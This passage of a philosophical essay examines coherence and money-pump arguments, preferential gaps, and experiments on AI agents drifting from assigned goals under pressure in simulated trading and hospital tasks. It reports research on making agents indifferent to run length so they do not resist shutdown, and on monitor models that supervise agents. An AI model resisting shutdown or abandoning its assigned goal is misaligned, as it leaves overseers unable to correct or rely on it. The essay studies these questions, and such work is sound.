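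The axiom of completeness is a substantive assumption, even though an agent offered two things has to do something. As Raz's test for incomparable values shows, having no preference is not always indifference. Thornley imagines someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. She prefers neither, and still prefers neither when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

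Let A be the egg, B the album, and A-minus the egg with a dollar less. She prefers A to A-minus but can't rank either against B. If a utility function represented her lack of preference as equality, it would assign B the same utility as both A and A-minus. A and A-minus would then have equal utility, even though she prefers A. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) makes the same point with pizza toppings.

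Now suppose she owns the egg and a trader offers her the album for it. She has no preference between the two, so she may accept. The trader then offers to return the egg for the album plus a dollar, and again she may accept. She ends up with the egg but a dollar poorer than if she had refused both trades, even though she knew about both offers in advance and never chose something she liked less than the alternative.

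But her preferences don't force her into this loss, because she could just as well have kept the album. Gustafsson remarks that such a pump is a poor way to make money, since the trader may only have exchanged an album for an egg.

### A rule that prevents the loss

Thornley's proposed rule removes the risk by forbidding an agent to choose anything it likes less than an option it turned down earlier. When she swapped the egg for the album, she turned down A. She likes A-minus less than A, so she refuses A-minus and keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she didn't prefer A-minus to the album.

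He also proves that the rule will never make her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own responses. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule could make her act against a preference only by forbidding B, because B is worse than A, and leaving her with C, which she likes less than B. By transitivity, C is then also worse than A. Since both B and C are worse than A, she would have kept A if she had foreseen this choice.

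The rule is itself a standing commitment. When the trader offers A-minus, the agent's preferences between her current options allow her to accept or refuse. She refuses because of something she did earlier and a policy she has kept since. The policy doesn't depend on what she wants, so a collector of eggs could follow it as well as a collector of albums. The case therefore supports the claim that an agent needs some standing commitment, but not that it needs a supreme end or a complete ranking of its ends.

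Gustafsson objects that the lost egg is a sunk cost. She can no longer have A when the second offer comes, so it is hard to see why having turned it down should count against A-minus. He argues that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. Since accepting the second offer isn't irrational, accepting the first must be, and he uses this conclusion to build a money pump that does force people with preferential gaps into a loss. Thornley replies that someone who follows his rule avoids a loss in that pump too. Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, but the prediction about AI concerns what capable agents will do. Even if breaking the rule isn't irrational, a capable agent may still have a reason to follow it. That reason seems good, since following the rule never makes the agent give up something it prefers and saves it from losses.

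Looking back at refused options may not be enough, though. Suppose the trader offers someone the album for her egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album. If she trades only for things she strictly prefers, a policy John Wentworth suggested, she would refuse the first offer and miss out on a dollar. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) therefore sets a higher standard, that an agent neither accept sure losses nor forgo sure gains, and offers a rule for choosing among whole plans to meet it.

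A commenter on Petersen's post objected that the rule merely narrows the agent's options at the start instead of gradually. An agent that commits to a plan may behave from then on as if it had a complete ranking. This is partly true of the woman with the album, who refuses A-minus as if she preferred the album. But if she had never turned down the better egg, she might have swapped the album for A-minus, and no single ranking of the objects fits both responses.

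An agent with such gaps in her preferences still has to meet other demands of consistency. Suppose a coin toss has put the egg in one box and the album in the other, and someone adds a dollar to the left-hand box. However the coin landed, she has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) that in such cases she must still prefer the box with the dollar, because it gives her the same chances of getting the egg or the album, each improved by a dollar.

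### Does consistency give an agent a goal?

Bales (2023) argues more broadly against the prediction about advanced AI in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*. In Riley Harris's summary, Bales denies that AI will necessarily avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and that we could predict the behaviour of a system that maximised expected utility. The album's owner shows how an agent can avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility. But even a perfect maximiser might have nothing that we would recognise as a goal.

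Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that maximising a utility function does not make an agent goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* states his argument as two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is directed at a goal. A robot that only twitches illustrates the first premise. If we assign a utility of 1 to the exact history of everything that happens after someone switches it on, and 0 to every other history, the robot maximises utility with every twitch.

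The trick depends on ranking whole histories rather than the states they lead to. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), written for the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of someone who pays an airline and ends up back at home with less money. The airline has not money-pumped her, because she wanted the trip. The candidate in the dean's office might also enjoy changing contracts. Plato's democratic man could be consistent in this sense too, if he values a life in which he acts on each desire in turn.

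Gustafsson blocks this move by treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. He thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about whether one has been money-pumped. This makes consistency rule out some behavior, but only by relying on a view about what is worth caring about, which we couldn't learn from the agent's trades alone. We therefore can't predict from consistency alone whether a machine will accumulate resources, finish a novel or twitch.

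### Is there still a pressure?

Grace accepts Shah's logical point but argues that the coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Most systems that people worry about do not just twitch arbitrarily. If a system already wants certain results, and its conflicting preferences keep preventing it from getting them, it would do better by its own standards with fewer conflicts. A system that could alter itself, as Omohundro imagined, would then have a reason to remove them. A second AI Impacts page, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, notes that the force applies only to entities with preferences that their own choices could thwart.

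This seems right, but the strength of the pressure to be consistent depends on circumstances. Circular preferences do no harm until someone exploits them, and few people ever meet an exploiter like the dean in Gustafsson's example. Removing every inconsistency could also take more effort than it is worth. Yudkowsky himself accepted that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems, although he thought a powerful machine's remaining mistakes might be too subtle for humans to see. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the selection against exploitable inconsistencies as one reason to expect utility maximisers, but it also counts the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback. Even where exploitation is a real risk, an agent with preferential gaps can avoid it by adopting a rule like Thornley's instead of ranking everything.

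Developers can also push models towards consistency. *Math for AI safety* points out that reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, gives them an explicit objective by scoring their actions with a numerical reward. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes testing and training models for consistency directly, without anyone having to label the right answers. One test would check whether a model's probabilities allow a Dutch book. Another would have the model choose what to buy at different prices and budgets, then check whether any utility function could explain its choices.

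Other researchers want AI systems to keep some options unranked. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects to the usual way of collecting human preferences for training, which makes people choose between every pair of answers and never lets them call the two incomparable. Forced choices can make a fully rational person look less rational. If an interviewer made the translator pick between the choir and her book on several evenings, he might record her as inconsistent when she had no ranking to report.

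Preferential gaps might also make an AI system easier to switch off. A system that prefers longer runs to shorter ones has a reason to resist shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues build on Thornley's work by training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent should do as well as it can within whatever length it gets, but choose among the available lengths at random. In small simulated grids, where an agent could lengthen its run by moving onto a button, the trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures. The experiments did not test whether the agents would keep these gaps when offered a series of trades.

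## Do AI agents keep to an assigned goal over long tasks?

An AI system with perfectly consistent preferences could still stray from its assigned task after several hours. Since 2025, researchers have tested for this by giving AI agents a goal, letting them work for a long time, and checking whether their actions still serve it. They call gradual departure from the assigned goal "goal drift".

Most of these agents run on a language model, a program trained to continue a text. Training also gives the model general dispositions, such as following instructions, being helpful and avoiding harm. In a repeating loop, the software around the model gives it a text, the model writes a request such as "buy 100 shares", and the software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. This growing text is the model's context. The assigned goal is usually at the start, in a set of instructions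 called the system prompt. The model itself normally doesn't change during a run, so the context has to carry the goal from one step to the next.

If the translator woke every day with no memory of her book, she would have to learn what she was doing from a diary. The first page would contain an instruction to finish the novel. By the fifth month, hundreds of later pages would record invitations from friends and how she answered them. If she had mostly gone out, that record would conflict with the instruction. An agent's context can also fill with actions that conflict with its assigned goal, and a program trained to continue texts may well continue that pattern. When the context grows too long, the software may also replace the older parts with a summary, which can leave things out.

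### A fund manager under pressure

In a May 2025 technical report, Arike, Donoway and colleagues put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each quarter, the agent received new prices and a budget, then traded stocks. It also received news stories and emails from investors that favoured the other goal, though none contained a direct order to change. Once the agent began to drift from its assigned goal, it also received news stories praising its new strategy.

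The researchers first ran each agent without pressure and recorded how much of its budget went into stocks that suited its goal. If this share fell from 80 to 60 per cent under pressure, the drift score was 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to seek profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 quarters, and agents told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The drift almost disappeared when the researchers added a few sentences telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal.

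Agents had more trouble switching goals at the right time. In another version, their instructions were to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions and sell their dirtiest stocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the steadiest of the four models, bought the right stocks after the switch in all 240 runs, even when the first phase had lasted 64 quarters and filled over 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

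Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the first phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, most agents drifted much less, so distance from the instructions doesn't explain much. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replaced replies. They concluded that agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behavior. They admit the evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Also, an agent that copies random strings can't buy anything, which counts as drift even though the agent hasn't adopted another goal.

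### Taking over from a drifting agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, March 2026) repeated the trading task with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. These models hardly drifted under 30 quarters of pressure, but GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still did.

In another experiment, GPT-4o mini drifted from its assigned goal for 30 quarters, and newer models were then tested on continuing from its record. The system prompt still stated the original goal, so the newer models had the information they needed to return to it, but several did not.

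| Test in the trading task | Models that did well | Models that had trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 30 quarters of pressure | All the newer models | GPT-4o mini |
| Taking over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further; Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, saw the right goal but pursued it badly |
| Taking over after GPT-4o mini had failed to switch goals properly, following a 32-quarter first phase | GPT-5.1 | Most others bought the right new stocks but kept the wrong old ones |
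| New system prompt with the opposite goal after 15 quarters | The GPT and Gemini models; Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on | Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off kept to the old goal |

How consistently a model follows its system prompt doesn't reliably predict how well it resists drift. Menon and colleagues tested whether the models that went astray did so because they give the system prompt too little authority over later messages. They put a profit goal in the system prompt and had a user ask for lower emissions straight afterwards. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3 followed it next most often, although it had been one of the easiest to lead astray, and the Gemini models mostly obeyed the user.

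Unclear instructions caused some of the trouble. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Without that sentence, the model may have been following the prompt as it interpreted it.

The researchers also built a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered much better in this task after taking over from GPT-4o mini, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Most people consider treating the sickest first decent medical practice, so an agent's drift might reflect values from training as much as a weakness in holding a goal. The samples were small, with ten runs per test in the trading task and five in the emergency room.

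### Losing the goal and losing its object

The translator could fail to revise chapter three because she forgets she meant to, or because she remembers but opens the file for chapter four. Arjmandi (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI agents in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*. In commitment drift, the intention is no longer part of the information the agent is working from. In binding drift, the agent keeps the intention but connects it to the wrong thing. The two would need different remedies, such as storing the plan outside the model for the first and reminding the agent what each goal refers to for the second.

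To separate them, Arjmandi built an agent for simple puzzle games in which ordinary code, not the language model, stores the plan and keeps track of the objects. The agent never abandoned the plan when the stored plan was switched on. With it switched off, the agent departed from the plan at every step the code could score, but still made no errors about objects.

This result, from August 2026, is weak evidence for the distinction. It comes from one game with three runs per condition, and one of the three runs without a stored plan produced nothing to score. In that condition, the code still worked out a plan but did not show it to the agent, so the agent could hardly have abandoned it. Arjmandi also could not produce binding drift, because the code prevents it by design. The agent completed no levels in 52 runs. The distinction still seems useful, but this experiment doesn't show that the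 two failures occur separately in ordinary agents.

A third way agents go wrong is by staying too long on one part of the task. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Shen, Gong and colleagues describe an agent that must identify an actress to answer a further question. Its first search finds her, but it makes three more searches about the same film. Each search looks reasonable by itself, as each step does to the self-torturer. In teams of agents, an agent that checks answers may keep rejecting good ones.

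Their remedy, published in October 2026, is a second model that monitors the first and occasionally intervenes. Without special training, it raised scores on seven sets of search questions by 1.84 points on average. After training, it raised them by 6.66 points while intervening less than once per task, and by 17.11 points when it intervened as often as possible. These gains show that outside supervision helps, but not how much of the original failure was drift, since a well-timed hint can also help an agent that is still pursuing its assigned goal.

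### Hours of work by the newest models

People now give agents much longer tasks than the trading task. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had four models build browser games from only a written specification and reference images. Median build times ranged from 2.6 to 7.9 hours across the models, and the software had to condense the context several times during a build. The researchers divided each run into quarters, sampled the agent's operations from each quarter, and had another language model judge whether they still served the task.

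Over whole runs, the share that did was 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 99.7 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1 for Kimi K3. The share did not fall towards the end of runs. On the largest games, Kimi K3's rose from 84.5 per cent in the first quarter of its runs to 96.2 in the last. Its lapses were mostly breaches of procedure, such as starting to write code when asked only to plan.

In the largest builds, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's operations that followed its original *plan* fell from 100 per cent at the start to 91.4 per cent in the last quarter. But nearly all the departures still served the goal, typically because the agent was doing work approved after it made the plan. Bratman's law student similarly changes her speciality without giving up on becoming a lawyer.

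These are the best results so far for long runs, and they make it hard to argue that agents simply forget what they are doing after a few hours. But nobody tried to persuade these agents to stop building the game. An agent can also stay on task and still do it badly. The best model scored 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether its games met the specification. Kimi K3 rarely lost track of the goal, but players seldom preferred its games, apparently because it mostly checked isolated pieces of code rather than the running game.

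### Consistent errors and random errors

When an agent does fail, it may be pursuing the wrong thing steadily, or it may be pursuing nothing in particular. In January 2026, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

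Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and A is correct. We can write A as (1, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0) and C as (0, 0, 1), and measure error by the squared distance from A, which is 2 for any wrong answer. A model that answers A four times in ten, B three times and C three times has an average answer of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Its bias² is the squared distance from that average to A, which is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.54. The model is wrong six times in ten, so its average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The remaining 0.66 is variance. Its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is 0.66/1.2, or 55 per cent.

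| Ten answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A four times, B three times, C three times | 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 55% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The last row is easy to misread. This model is nearly always right and its answers scatter much less than those in the row above, but it has the highest error-incoherence because its few errors are almost entirely random. A high figure therefore doesn't mean that a model behaves erratically most of the time. (The researchers mainly used a version based on logarithms, and got similar results with this one.)

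The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. This share was also clearly larger in a model's longer attempts at the *same* question, though longer and shorter attempts were right about equally often, so the difficulty of the questions can't fully explain the pattern. But length itself may not be the cause. When the researchers told models to reason for longer, the random share fell slightly in every model but one. Perhaps a model that gets confused both reasons for longer and answers more randomly.

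Model size had mixed effects. Among the Qwen3 models, larger models made fewer errors of both kinds. On easy questions, the random share of their errors fell with size, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, although that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, as if they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

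Averaging several attempts reduces the random part of a model's error. If the model in the third row of the table averaged ten independent attempts, its variance would fall from 0.66 to 0.066, its bias would stay the same, and its error-incoherence would drop to about 11 per cent. An agent that has sold shares or deleted a file usually can't undo the action to make more attempts and average them.

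Hägele and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they infer that the failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they accept that bias could come to dominate if developers train a system towards the wrong objective. Their measure also compares separate attempts at a task rather than different moments within one attempt, so ten agents that each pursued a different wrong aim with perfect persistence would score much like ten agents with no aim.

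### Steady preferences in larger models

An earlier study seems to point the other way. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, February 2025) reported that larger models have more coherent preferences. The researchers described 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They repeated each choice and swapped the order of the options, since a model might favour whichever came first.

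The researchers then looked for circular preferences, like those of the dean's job candidate. If a model chose by tossing coins, its preferences would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. A single utility function also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

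Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues asked which outcome a model would choose, and the model replied with one letter. Hägele and colleagues measured how a model's results vary when it gets something wrong, often after a long stretch of work. The translator could rank the same ten novels in the same order every morning and still make different mistakes each time she translated a difficult page. Combining repeated choices also reduces random variation, as averaging attempts does. The two studies agree where they are most comparable, since Hägele and colleagues found that larger models become *more* consistent on easy questions.

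The coherence is also weaker evidence of a stable end than it sounds. The models had to choose one option in each pair, so the test could not distinguish a complete ranking from one with preferential gaps. A model could also rank 500 outcomes without any circular preferences and never act to bring about its top choice.

One of their smaller experiments bears on preference reversals. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and another sum after a delay of one to sixty months, and found that a hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers much better than an exponential one. But the delays were hypothetical, and GPT-4o may simply have reproduced how people write about money.

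### Drift, obedience and temptation

Deciding whether a change counts as drift requires a view about which changes are justified. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that there is still no standard criterion for this. An agent may be doing its job when it reorders its priorities after new intelligence arrives, but not when it follows a mistaken reading of its orders. The same difficulty arises in the trading task, where one of the messages used to draw the agent away from its profit goal reports heavy metals in the groundwater near the firm's facilities. Few people would admire a human manager who read that message and changed nothing, even though she would have kept to her goal.

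An agent can also appear to keep to a goal when it is only following an instruction that is always in view. In the trading experiments, the model received the system prompt again at every step. GPT-5.1 resisted drift better than any other model that Menon and colleagues tested, but it also took up the opposite goal as soon as they rewrote the prompt. So it seems to follow its current instructions steadily, whatever they are. Most developers want this from an assistant, but if the translator dropped her novel as soon as someone replaced the contract on her desk, we would doubt that the novel had ever been an end of hers. Qwen3 carried on with the old goal after the prompt changed, which suggests that a record of past conduct can sustain a goal as well as undermine one. A more demanding test would delete the goal halfway through a run without replacing it. The results might also differ for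 goals that a model acquired in training, which Arike and colleagues did not study.

Some drifting agents resemble the akratic, or weak-willed, person because they state the right goal and act against it. But GPT-5 mini did better with a clearer prompt, which suggests that misunderstanding explains part of this. Other agents look more like people who have changed their minds. When Arike and colleagues combined the change of goals with hostile messages and asked each agent at the end what its goal was, GPT-4o mini named something other than its assigned goal in most runs.

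To show that an agent had been *tempted*, an experimenter would have to find that its ranking changed under pressure and changed back afterwards, as the translator's does by midnight. In these experiments the hostile messages continued until the end, so nobody found out what the agents would have done after they stopped. An experimenter could easily test this by sending the emails for ten quarters, stopping, and seeing whether the agent goes back to its old stocks without being told.
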